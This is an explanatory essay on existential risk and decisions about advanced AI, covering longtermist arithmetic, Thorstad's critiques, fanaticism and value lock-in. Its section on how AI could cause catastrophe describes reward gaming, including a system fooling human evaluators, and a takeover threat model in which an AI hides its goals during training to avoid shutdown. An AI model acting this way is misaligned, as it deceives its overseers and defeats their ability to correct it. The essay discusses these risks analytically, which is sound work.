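# Existential risk, human resilience and decisions about advanced AI

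## What existential risk means, and which AI decisions it bears on

An existential risk is a chance that humanity loses its long-term potential, either because everyone dies or because the survivors and their descendants never recover. Asteroid strikes have always posed a small risk of this kind. Most people who study the subject now worry more about dangers humans have created: nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

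The study of existential risk developed mainly among philosophers, including Derek Parfit, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. Economists came to it later. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a public lecture, calls their long neglect of the subject surprising, because economics studies choice under scarcity and extinction would leave nobody to choose.

Some of these writers hold that decisions about AI should give special weight to the chance of such a disaster. One argument starts from the enormous number of people who might live in the future, while another relies only on how much people alive today could lose. Critics answer that nobody knows the probabilities well enough to act on them, or that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI is already doing.

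### Extinction, collapse and global catastrophe

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defined an existential catastrophe as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. A catastrophe qualifies only if that loss is permanent, however many people die. Shulman and Thornley note in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that this is a demanding standard, since an event does not qualify if humanity ever recovers, even after many millennia. Existential risk is the probability of such a catastrophe. An estimate of it means little unless it specifies a cause and a period, such as AI over the next hundred years.

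Extinction is the clearest case. The Australian Treasury lecture expresses what is special about it with a standard formula for social welfare:

$$W = E\int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\,u(c_t)\,S_t\,dt$$

Here $c_t$ is consumption at time $t$, $u$ is the wellbeing people get from it, $\rho$ is the rate at which society discounts the future, and $E$ is the average over possible outcomes. $S_t$ is 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. In a war or depression, $c_t$ falls and later recovers. After extinction, $S_t$ stays at 0, so all later terms drop out of the sum.

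The lecture also counts a disaster as existential if it permanently rules out recovery. The formula fits this case less neatly because the survivors would still consume something, so $S_t$ would stay at 1 while $c_t$ stayed low for ever. Civilisational collapse, meaning the loss of large-scale social order and industry, is therefore existential only if recovery is impossible.

"Global catastrophe" is a cruder term that counts deaths. Shulman and Thornley set the threshold at 5 billion.

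| Class | What happens | Existential? | An AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Every human dies | Yes | AI systems with goals nobody intended take control, and nobody survives |
| Unrecoverable collapse | Order and industry fail and never return | Yes | A takeover attempt fails, but the conflict leaves scattered survivors who never rebuild |
| Recoverable collapse | Order and industry fail, then return, perhaps centuries later | No | Power, water and communications networks that depend on AI fail together for years |
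| Global catastrophe | At least 5 billion people die | Only if humanity never recovers | A small group uses AI to design and release a pathogen |

The rows overlap. A pandemic that kills 5 billion people is a global catastrophe by any definition, but whether it is also an existential one depends on what the other 3 billion manage to do afterwards, so people living through it could not tell which it was. Ord put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over a century at about 5%, but the existential risk from nuclear war at only about 1 in 1,000. The fiftyfold gap reflects his judgement about recovery, and someone less confident of recovery could accept the 5% but would put the existential risk higher.

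### How AI could bring a catastrophe about

The route that gets most attention is misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of goals that its developers or users did not intend. Developers train a system with a reward function, which scores its outputs, and an algorithm that adjusts the system to score higher. Expressing what people want as a score has turned out to be very hard. Shulman and Thornley collect examples. One system paused a game of Tetris for ever to avoid losing, and another used a camera angle to fool human evaluators into thinking a robot hand had done its task. A third learned to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the stage. When researchers moved the coin, the system kept running to the right, because it had learned to play well but had picked up the wrong goal.

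In a game, a goal nobody chose is harmless, because someone can switch the system off or correct the score. The worry is that a more capable system could work out that being switched off would defeat its goal. It would then have reason to perform well in training, hide its goal, and wait until AI systems together were strong enough to defeat any human response. The coin experiment is good evidence that training can instil a goal nobody chose, but it provides no evidence about concealment, which would take a far more capable system.

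Misuse can occur without such a failure, since the AI does what its user asks. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to use biological agents to kill large numbers of people, but a lack of technology and expertise held it back. An AI system that supplied the expertise would remove one of those obstacles for another such group.

The remaining route is a gradual loss of human influence. Companies, armies and governments hand work and decisions to AI because it is cheaper or better, until people no longer have the bargaining power or the understanding to change course. This could happen without an attack or any deaths. Whether it counts as existential depends, again, on whether people could get their influence back. Researchers tend to group it with extinction. For example, Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which machine-learning researchers estimated a single probability covering both human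 extinction and "permanent and severe disempowerment".

### Four distinctions for reasoning about risk

Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A 1-in-1,000 chance of 5 billion deaths has an expected toll of 5 million. A measure that halves the chance therefore saves 2.5 million lives in expectation, even though it will almost certainly save nobody. This reasoning leads people who accept it to care a great deal about unlikely disasters, which is often why others distrust it.

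Period risk is the chance of catastrophe in one stretch of time, given survival until then. Cumulative risk is the chance of catastrophe at any point over several such periods. Shulman and Thornley combine Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to get a 17% risk of global catastrophe over a century. If the risk per decade, $x$, is constant, then $1-(1-x)^{10} = 0.17$, so $x$ is about 1.85%. A risk of 17% in every century would leave humanity roughly a 16% chance of getting through ten centuries, so a long future requires the period risk to fall eventually.

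A state risk builds up for as long as a dangerous condition lasts, while a transition risk comes once, when a new technology arrives. A standoff between two nuclear powers adds a little state risk every year. Switching on the first superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks, would be a transition risk. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease. Leaving the disease alone adds a small danger each day, while the danger of the operation comes all at once. He concedes that there may be a series of releases that each change the economy a bit, rather than a single "launch". In that case the transition risk is spread over years and starts to look more like a state risk.

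The last distinction is between person-affecting views, which count only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway, and impersonal views, which also count lives that would otherwise never begin. Suppose that everyone alive became infertile tomorrow and then lived a long and comfortable life. On a person-affecting view, the loss would be those people's grief and loneliness. On an impersonal view, it would also include all the generations that never came, and they would make up nearly all of it. A disaster that killed everybody next year would be terrible on either view, but far worse on an impersonal one.

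### AI in December 2026

These questions have become pressing because AI is improving fast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress by time horizon, the length of task (measured in the time a skilled person would need) that a model completes half the time. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that on METR's original chart, the time horizon of leading models doubled every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the chart in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that the abilities useful for AI research were still improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. The same month, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, sharply shortened its timelines. In *Q3.5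 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately and substantially slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than employ the best human team in the world without AI. Less than three months earlier, the forecaster with the shortest timelines had given even odds of this happening before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If they are even roughly right, governments and companies have a year or two to settle matters that would normally take them much longer.

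The doubling time for METR's time horizons looks solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

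What the horizons imply about ordinary work is less clear. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google, and found that at 80% reliability the extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI's work and 41 times too long for Google's. This does not refute METR's own measurements, because Naam tested extrapolations, and at a stricter success rate. But it is strong evidence against reading a 24-hour time horizon as three days of unsupervised office work. Models also show weak judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful.

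The forecasts are based on narrower evidence than the horizons are. Their largest input was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that progress at Anthropic, a leading AI developer, was about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by a figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

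The forecasters have also overestimated the pace of AI progress before. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario and found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The scenario had AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Even at 65% of the predicted pace, they estimate, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, or somewhat later if growth in computing power slows.

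Shulman and Thornley allowed that the constant rate of 1.85% a decade might overstate the risk in the coming decade, because the dangerous years for AI could come later. If the November forecasts are right, the rate would instead understate that risk, because much of the century's AI risk would fall within the next few years.

### Four decisions

Four decisions about AI depend on how much weight existential risk deserves:

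1. How much to spend on safety. Money and talented researchers can go into aligning, testing and monitoring AI systems, or into making them more capable.
2. When to build and release stronger systems. Waiting gives safety research time to catch up. Meanwhile people go on dying of diseases that a superintelligence might cure, and state risks from other sources keep building up.
3. What to require of developers by law. Companies and countries in a race have reason to cut corners, and Shulman and Thornley describe a "winner's curse" that makes this worse: the developer most likely to deploy a dangerous system is the one that most underestimates the danger. One careful company cannot fix that alone.
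4. How to prepare for failure. Refuges that help survivors rebuild, for instance, would do nothing to prevent a disaster, but they could make the difference between a collapse that humanity recovers from and one that it does not.

A simple model in the Treasury lecture helps relate these decisions to one another. It treats the probability of extinction as a function $\delta(A, D)$, which rises with the stock of dangerous capability, $A$, and falls with the stock of defensive capacity, $D$. Delay holds down $A$. Safety spending and preparation mostly raise $D$, and laws can do either. Safety spending can also raise $A$, because a technique that makes a model easier to control can make it easier to sell, and the revenue helps pay for a more capable successor.

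## The argument from the size of the future

Far more people may live in the future than have lived so far. Some philosophers conclude that making extinction slightly less likely would do more good than almost anything else people could do with the same money. Their argument has five premises:

1. The future could contain vastly more lives than the present.
2. Those lives matter as much as present ones.
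3. Extinction would prevent all of them.
4. People alive today can make extinction less likely.
5. When the outcome is uncertain, people should choose the option with the highest expected value.

Hardly anyone disputes that extinction would prevent all later human lives. Critics have attacked each of the other premises, but some of the most damaging objections are to the arithmetic and would apply even if the ethical premises were true.

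### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that most people think the step from peace to the 99% war is the bigger one, but he thought the step from the 99% war to extinction was very much bigger.

Derek Parfit believed that most people see a greater difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of humanity than between that war and one that kills everyone. If only deaths counted, they would be right. With 8 billion people alive, the 99% war would kill about 7.9 billion, and killing everyone would add only another 80 million. Parfit thought the second difference was greater because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. The 80 million survivors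 could have nearly all of civilised history ahead of them. This argument assumes that they would recover. If they never did, the 99% war would itself be an existential catastrophe, and most of the difference between the two wars would disappear.

Parfit expected two groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would regret the lost happiness, while people who care little about the sum of happiness but a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world would regret the lost achievements. So someone can accept Parfit's ranking without believing that it is good to create more happy people. But that person has less reason to treat the loss as proportional to the number of future lives, because a population a million times larger would not obviously produce art a million times better.

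### Counting future lives

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, estimate the size of the future by multiplying the number of people a region could support by the time humanity might live there. A million years on Earth at 10 billion lives a century comes to $10^{14}$ lives. Filling the Solar System would allow $10^{27}$, and filling the Milky Way $10^{36}$. Filling the galaxy greatly raises the expected total even if it is very unlikely. A 0.01% credence (degree of belief) in it adds $10^{32}$ lives, so how someone divides the other 99.99% hardly matters. According to a summary of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Greaves and MacAskill conclude that any reasonable estimate of the expected number is at least $10^{24}$.

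Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley argue in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* that the moral importance of an event does not depend on when it happens, so these future lives count as much as present ones. Discounting future wellbeing, as the $\rho$ in the Treasury lecture's formula allows, would make them count for less. At 1% a year, one life today would count as much as about 21,000 lives a thousand years from now. But by the same reasoning, an eleventh-century king should have saved one subject rather than 21,000 people alive today, which is hard to believe.

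Someone who takes a person-affecting view is harder to answer. On that view, the argument from the size of the future fails, and the case against extinction has to depend on what people now alive would lose.

Greaves and MacAskill cite the search for dangerous asteroids as evidence that people can reduce the risk. They estimate that the early searches of the 1980s and 1990s had an expected cost of 14 cents per life saved, counting future lives. Distributing bednets against malaria saves a life for around $4,000. However, the cost per life saved is unusually easy to estimate for asteroid searches, because craters and telescope observations show how often large objects hit the Earth, and there is no similar record for AI.

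### Trading delay against risk

Bostrom argued in "Astronomical Waste" (2003) that utilitarians should put the safety of technological development far above its speed. He held this view even though he estimated that every second of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, loses at least 100 trillion potential lives. If a good future would last a billion years and every year of it would be equally valuable, starting a year late would lose a billionth of the total, while raising the chance of getting there by one percentage point would gain a hundredth of it. One percentage point is therefore worth a delay of ten million years. The same priority underlies maxipok, his rule of thumb that people should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

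The exchange rate depends on the assumption that humanity would last about a billion years if it survived the present danger.

### What happens if the risk stays high

The philosopher David Thorstad has attacked that assumption in detail. For the sake of argument he accepts that future lives count fully and that people should maximise expected value.

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) criticises, among other things, a calculation that Bostrom published in 2013. Bostrom assumed, in what he considered a conservative estimate, that a billion people live on Earth for a billion years, which makes $10^{16}$ lives. Cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. Thorstad objects that this means cutting the cumulative risk over ten million centuries, whereas people today can affect only the risk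 in this century and perhaps a few after it. For humanity to have even a 1-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to fall below about 2 in a million per century. Many writers who worry about existential risk put this century's risk at 15–20%, around 100,000 times higher.

In comments on *Three mistakes*, Ord replied that people today do not have to bring about this fall in risk. They only have to get humanity through the present danger, and later generations might then achieve the low risk. He thought that even a one-in-a-million chance of that would be enough for Bostrom's estimate. The logic is right, but the figure is too low for Bostrom's conservative case, because it would reduce 100 million lives to 100. Ord's own best guess was much higher. A 10% chance would give 10 million lives.

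Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) uses a model of Ord's to work out what follows if the risk never falls. Suppose that every century humanity survives has the same value, $v$, and that every century carries the same risk of extinction, $r$. The expected value of the future is

$$V = v\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}(1-r)^i = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

If $r$ is 20%, the whole future is worth only $4v$, or four centuries. If $r$ is 0.1%, it is worth $999v$.

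Now suppose that safety work cuts this century's risk by a fraction $f$, from $r$ to $(1-f)r$, and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by $fr$. Surviving it is worth $v$ for the century itself plus $v(1-r)/r$ for everything afterwards, which adds up to $v/r$. So the gain is

$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv$$

Cutting this century's risk by a given fraction is worth the same whether the risk is high or low, because a higher risk gives safety work more to remove but also shortens the future that the work protects. If the risk is 20%, halving it raises the chance of survival from 80% to 90%. Survival is worth $5v$, so the gain is $0.5v$, half the value of one ordinary century. Halving a 2% risk gains the same amount. Even removing this century's risk completely would gain only $v$.

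A cut of a given number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. One point is worth $0.05v$ when the risk is 20% and $0.5v$ when it is 2%. People who emphasise how high the risk is to win support for reducing it may therefore be weakening their own case. Ord had made much the same point in *The Precipice*. The result also undermines Bostrom's exchange rate, since $0.05v$ is about five years of human life at its present value, far less than ten million years.

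Thorstad considers several assumptions that would make the gain larger. If safety work halved the risk in every future century, the gain would be $5v$. If each century were more valuable than the last, so that the $n$th was worth $n$ times as much as this one, halving this century's risk would gain $2.5v$. Growth with the square of $n$ would give $22.5v$, and growth with the cube about $300v$, which is a lot even for a pessimist. Growth might be cubic if humanity settled space in every direction at a steady speed. Thorstad answers that the expansion would have to start soon to make this difference, and that population forecasts are evidence against this.

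### Other dangers and falling populations

The same arithmetic lowers the value of work on any single danger, because the people it saves may die of something else. Thorstad's example is a widely cited 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that humanity would otherwise keep a population of 10 billion for a million years. On one of their three models, the spending would cost $18–50 per year of life saved. Thorstad calculates that if the total risk is 20% a century and the spending reduces only this century's risk, the cost rises to $35,000–100,000. With a total risk of 1% a century, it is $1,800–5,000. He estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

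Ord thought that assuming the risk stays high was more contentious than assuming humanity lasts as long as a typical species. He added that the nautilus family has survived for 500 million years, so even a 1-in-400 chance of matching it would put humanity's expected lifespan above a million years. But the nautilus's record is evidence that natural risks can be very low, which pessimists already believe, and it provides little evidence about the risks that humans create, such as nuclear weapons.

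The number of future lives also depends on how many children people choose to have. Greaves and MacAskill count the people a region could support, rather than the number likely to live there. Most demographers expect the world's population to peak by 2100 and then fall, perhaps permanently, because people who could afford large families no longer want them. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, even if no catastrophe occurs. In that case, future people would outnumber the living by only about three to one, and counting them would not change priorities much.

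Nobody can forecast family size a thousand years ahead. Groups with high fertility might make up a growing share of the population, although Thorstad points out that their fertility is falling quickly too. Ord replied that adding a scenario of permanent decline would hardly change the expected value. He is right about the arithmetic, because someone 99% sure of a permanent decline would divide the expected value by 100, and it would still be enormous. But nearly all of that value would then come from the 1% of cases in which the demographers are wrong.

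Rapid expansion into space does not remove the problem. Christian Tarsney modelled a humanity that, after a thousand years, begins to spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. In his model, work on survival beats global health spending if the risk of extinction is below about 1.3% a century. Thorstad kept the model but let each colony grow for a thousand years before sending out settlers, and the threshold fell to about 0.15%. He allows that digital minds (conscious software) might behave differently, since their makers could program them to expand. Anyone who relies on this possibility has to care mainly about the safety of digital populations, perhaps at the expense of human ones.

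### The time of perils

All of these results change if the risk is high now but later becomes very low, as the time of perils hypothesis, named after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan's, holds. In the earlier example, safety work halves a 20% risk this century. If the risk then drops to 0.1% a century and stays there, surviving this century is worth $v + 999v = 1{,}000v$. The ten percentage points of survival that the work adds are worth $100v$, which is 200 times the gain when the risk stays at 20%.

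At $4,000 a life, $1 billion spent on bednets saves 250,000 people. Suppose that each century contains 10 billion lives. If the risk stays at 20% per century, $1 billion of safety work must remove one part in 40,000 of this century's risk to do as much good as the bednets. If the risk falls to 0.1% per century after this one, removing one part in 8 million is enough.

More generally, if the dangerous period lasts $N$ centuries and the risk afterwards is $r_l$, cutting this century's risk by a fraction $f$ gains

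$$fv\left[1-(1-r)^N\right] + fr(1-r)^{N-1}\,\frac{v(1-r_l)}{r_l}$$

When the value is large, nearly all of it comes from the second term. That term shrinks quickly as $N$ grows, because humanity has to survive every dangerous century before it reaches a safe one. The table shows the gain from halving a 20% risk this century.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
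|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10v | 8v | 4v | 1.8v | 0.6v |
| 0.1% | 100v | 80v | 41v | 14v | 1.9v |
| 0.01% | 1,000v | 800v | 410v | 135v | 15v |

So the dangerous period has to be short and the later risk has to be very low. Thorstad doubts we have good reason to expect both. Technology created the present danger, and future technology will be more powerful, so the obvious guess might be that the risk will rise.

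Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser. Thorstad finds this too vague to assess, so he considers particular virtues, such as unity. A country with 5% of the world's people bears a twentieth of the loss from extinction. If all countries acted as one, the reason to prevent extinction would be at most 20 times stronger. Even if the risk decreased in proportion, it would fall from 20% to 1%, which corresponds to the top row of the table.

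Leopold Aschenbrenner offered an economic argument that Thorstad takes more seriously. In his model, risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. As people get richer, extra consumption improves their lives less and they have more to lose, so a society that allocates its resources well moves workers into safety work. Risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that technology, more than consumption, drives the risks from AI and engineered pathogens. Aschenbrenner also assumes that societies allocate resources optimally, but each country has reason to leave the cost of safety to the others, so existing governments might not end the time of perils even if a sensible world government would. Thorstad also doubts that settling other planets would make humanity safe soon enough. *Space settlement and the time of perils* disputes this.

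### Could aligned AI end the danger?

Thorstad gives AI only a footnote in *High risk, low reward*. He mentions the idea that AI could put civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks, but leaves it for another occasion. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) concluded only that the arguments that do not appeal to AI are too weak. A reader of Harris's summary of *High risk, low reward* complained that artificial general intelligence is the main reason most people believe in the time of perils. Another reader defended the omission and called the hope that aligned AI would fix everything "severely unproven".

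Appealing to AI has the clear advantage of explaining why the danger would be short. If most of the risk comes from the arrival of superintelligence, humanity runs that risk once. Afterwards, AI systems that shared human goals could watch for engineered pathogens, develop defences quickly and help states check that their rivals were keeping agreements. The transition could begin within a year or two, according to the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

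It is much less clear that the later risk would be low enough. A fall from 20% to 1% a century would be a great achievement, but the gain would still be only $10v$. Reaching 0.1% or less would require keeping AI systems aligned through every later upgrade and preventing every hostile state or group from building a dangerous one. A single authority might manage this. But if that authority turned out badly, people might never be able to remove it, which could also be an existential catastrophe.

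*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025), by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, argues that a defender of the argument needs only a modest credence in a safe period. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance to the risk staying at 20% forever and a 10% chance to its dropping to 0.1% next century. The expected value of the later centuries is then $0.9 \times 4v + 0.1 \times 999v$, or about $104v$. Halving this century's risk therefore gains about $10v$, some twenty times as much as if the risk were certain to stay high. Averaging the risks instead of the values would give a constant risk of about 18%, and wrongly make the later centuries worth only about $4.6v$.

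I think Thorstad's critics win this exchange.

A sceptic would need a credence in a safe period below about half of one per cent for it to add less than the $0.5v$ that is there anyway, and it is hard to see what evidence could justify such confidence. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply to Thorstad, quotes Nick Beckstead's remark that either a very high or a very low probability of surviving a full billion years would seem overconfident. The centuries are probably not independent gambles, since a civilisation that has made itself safe in one century has a good chance of staying safe in the next. If they were independent, multiplying the chances of surviving each century would give a very low probability of surviving them all.

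Still, $10v$ is far from astronomical. The gain is roughly proportional to the credence in a safe period divided by the risk during it. If that risk is one in a million per century instead of 0.1%, a 10% credence gives about $10{,}000v$. No observation so far favours either figure, yet the choice between them changes the gain a thousandfold. Bentham's Bulldog goes much further, starting from an estimate of $10^{52}$ future people and arguing that even this is too low.

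The appeal to AI also adds the premise that AI, if used well, would remove nearly every other danger. As one reader of *Contra Thorstad* pointed out, the original argument required only that a technology be dangerous and the future large. People who do not expect superintelligence have little reason to accept the added premise.

### Fanaticism

Ord suggested that Thorstad would have done better to question using expected value. He thought the estimates might be roughly correct as averages but get much of their size from a few extreme outcomes, and that perhaps people should not compare such prospects by their averages.

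Philosophers use the word "fanaticism" for the view that, for any certain benefit and any probability of success, however small, some prize is large enough to make a gamble on it better than the certain benefit. Anyone who maximises expected value and sets no limit on how good an outcome can be has to accept this. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that their treatment of very small probabilities is controversial and that their argument may depend on it.

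Fanaticism has some absurd consequences. Suppose a stranger asks a woman for her wallet and promises to save a quadrillion lives by magic in return. She thinks there is a one in a trillion chance that he can do it. The expected number of lives saved is 1,000, so fanaticism implies that she should hand over the wallet. If she hesitates, he can raise the expected number by promising to save more lives.

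The St Petersburg game, which Bentham's Bulldog discusses, raises a similar problem without a dishonest stranger. Someone tosses a coin until it lands tails and pays the player $2^n$ units of wellbeing, where $n$ is the number of tosses. The player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. A fanatic should therefore give up any finite amount of wellbeing to play, even though the chance of winning 8 units or fewer is 7/8.

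The argument has a worse problem when the possible value is infinite. Bentham's Bulldog argues that any chance of creating infinite value makes the far future outweigh everything else. A reader replied that if a remote possibility gives one option infinite expected value, it does the same for every other option. Expected value theory then cannot rank safety work above bednets, or above doing nothing. Thorstad also doubts that infinite value is achievable, because humanity can reach only a finite region of space.

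Rejecting fanaticism is not easy either. A 99% chance of saving 10 million lives looks better than saving a million for certain. Suppose this is the first step in a series of gambles, each offering ten times as many lives as the one before at 99% of its probability. Each gamble looks better than the last, but after 2,000 steps the probability of success is about 1 in 500 million. To avoid preferring the final gamble to the certainty, someone has to reject one of the steps, even though it offers ten times as many lives for a slightly lower chance, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

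A rule of ignoring very small probabilities has its own drawbacks. If each of 8 billion people exposed somebody else to a one-in-a-million chance of death and ignored the risk, about 8,000 people would die.

The philosopher Michael Huemer proposed a way to keep using expected value while avoiding some of its absurd results. He argued that the chance of anyone delivering a promised prize falls faster than the prize grows. This is sensible to believe about strangers who promise a quadrillion lives. Bentham's Bulldog objects that even slight doubt about this pattern makes the expected value enormous again. That is true, but the doubt matters only to someone who already lets tiny probabilities decide what to do.

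This threatens the argument about extinction only where the argument relies on tiny probabilities. A 20% risk of catastrophe is not tiny, and neither is a 10% chance of a safe period afterwards. One donor's chance of making the difference may be minute, but so is one voter's, and a large programme could have a much better chance. Someone who ignores every possibility below one in a million can therefore still accept the gain of $10v$ from halving this century's risk. They would ignore the one-in-a-trillion chance that Bentham's Bulldog gives to exponential growth in the number of happy minds, and so would also set aside the claim that depends on it, that the far future outweighs every other concern.

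## Permanent losses short of extinction

In the simplest version of Thorstad's model, every century that humanity survives has the same value, whoever is in charge. But people could survive for a very long time under a government they cannot remove, or in an economy that no longer needs them. How much weight such futures deserve depends partly on how bad they would be and partly on whether anyone could escape them.

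### Maxipok and the assumption behind it

Maxipok is the principle that anyone who wants to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. If two policies give the same chance of an OK outcome, they rank equally under maxipok, even if one would lead to a much better society. Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if they span a continuous range.

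Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), published by Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. Under their strict definition, the future will almost certainly have either close to zero value or close to some very high value, and nothing people do can move it to a value in between.

To show what maxipok leaves out, they split the value of an action into two parts. Let $P$ be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and $K$ the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. A future after a catastrophe counts as zero. Compared with a baseline $b$, in which the decision-maker wastes the time or money, an action $x$ gains

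$$EV_x - EV_b = (P_x - P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x - K_b)$$

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making the future better if no catastrophe happens. Maxipok is based only on the first, which is safe if the second is always comparatively small.

The main example is a world in which terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. The risk of extinction this century is 1%, and a strong world government would remove it. That government would also permanently reduce cultural diversity and tighten control over citizens, making the future 5% less valuable. If a free future is worth 1, the world government gains 0.01 by preventing extinction but loses 0.05 by making the future worse. Under maxipok, it would still be the right choice because it removes the extinction risk.

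The example works only if the danger is brief. If the 1% risk recurred every century for six centuries, the total risk would be nearly 6%, and the world government would be the better choice. So the longer someone expects the time of perils to last, the more willing they should be to accept permanent losses for safety.

### Are likely futures all or nothing?

Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible path over time. If so, a society that survives with decent values would end up close to that path whatever else it did. MacAskill and Assadi give the counterexample of an immortal dictator, who could learn what is good and not care, or arrange never to hear the arguments. They also consider the hope that very rich people will run out of selfish things to buy and spend the rest of their money on doing good, but some might instead spend it on building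 endless temples to their favourite god.

Dichotomy might also be true because value has a ceiling. Perhaps a hundred billion people living happily on Earth would be nearly as good as anything could be, so that survival almost guarantees a near-best future. But suffering does not seem to have a floor. There are roughly $10^{22}$ star systems within reach, and filling them all with misery would be vastly worse than one happy planet is good. MacAskill and Assadi conclude that, on this view, even a minuscule chance of that outcome would make human survival bad in expectation, so the view would not support maxipok. However, someone who ignores tiny probabilities can avoid this conclusion.

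A third possibility is that the best use of resources is thousands of times better than nearly all the others, so any civilisation that missed it would achieve almost nothing by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next most intense, but this is weak evidence about the best possible use of a galaxy.

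Even if the best use of resources is that much better, different groups may control different resources. If 30% of all resources went to the best use, the future would be worth about 30% of the maximum, which falls in the gap that would be empty if Dichotomy were true. This is the most convincing of their objections, though it works best when there are only a few groups. With millions of groups, the differences between them would tend to average out, and it would be hard for anyone today to shift the average.

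### How AI and space settlement could fix an outcome

Someone could reject Dichotomy and still doubt that anything except extinction has permanent effects. Past dictatorships ended because rulers died, successors had different aims and officials stopped obeying.

Advanced AI could remove these causes of change. A government could order AI systems to enforce a constitution. The systems could store copies of themselves in many places, compare their current goals with the originals, and reload an earlier version if the goals had shifted. They could also stop anyone from amending the constitution or building a rival system. A dictator could start without all of these capabilities. MacAskill and Assadi describe one who secures power for ten years, uses that time to find a way to hold it for twenty more, and gets advanced AI before the twenty years end.

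Decisions about who owns and governs space could be just as permanent. MacAskill and Assadi think that a group holding a star system could probably defend it against a much richer attacker, because of the distance, the difficulty of hitting targets light years away, and the defender's ability to put up dust clouds or threaten to destroy the resources. The first division of the stars might therefore last indefinitely, along with the values of whoever got each share. Closer to home, Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company with a temporary technological lead could seize unclaimed resources in the solar system. With perhaps a billion times as much energy as the sunlight reaching Earth provides, it could dominate everyone else without fighting. (Whether settlements would help humanity survive is a separate question.)

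None of this has happened yet, and the case for it is mostly theoretical. MacAskill and Assadi consider lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill is "not very confident" that such events will occur, but thinks they are likely enough to be worth steering. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, calls his main discussion of the idea "pretty hand-wavy". Exact copying would preserve an AI system's instructions, but they might not keep their meaning in situations their writers did not foresee.

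The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, that even a power that dominated Earth would face competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. Such competition may prevent a lock-in from lasting forever, but a much shorter one would still be bad enough.

### What to work on besides survival

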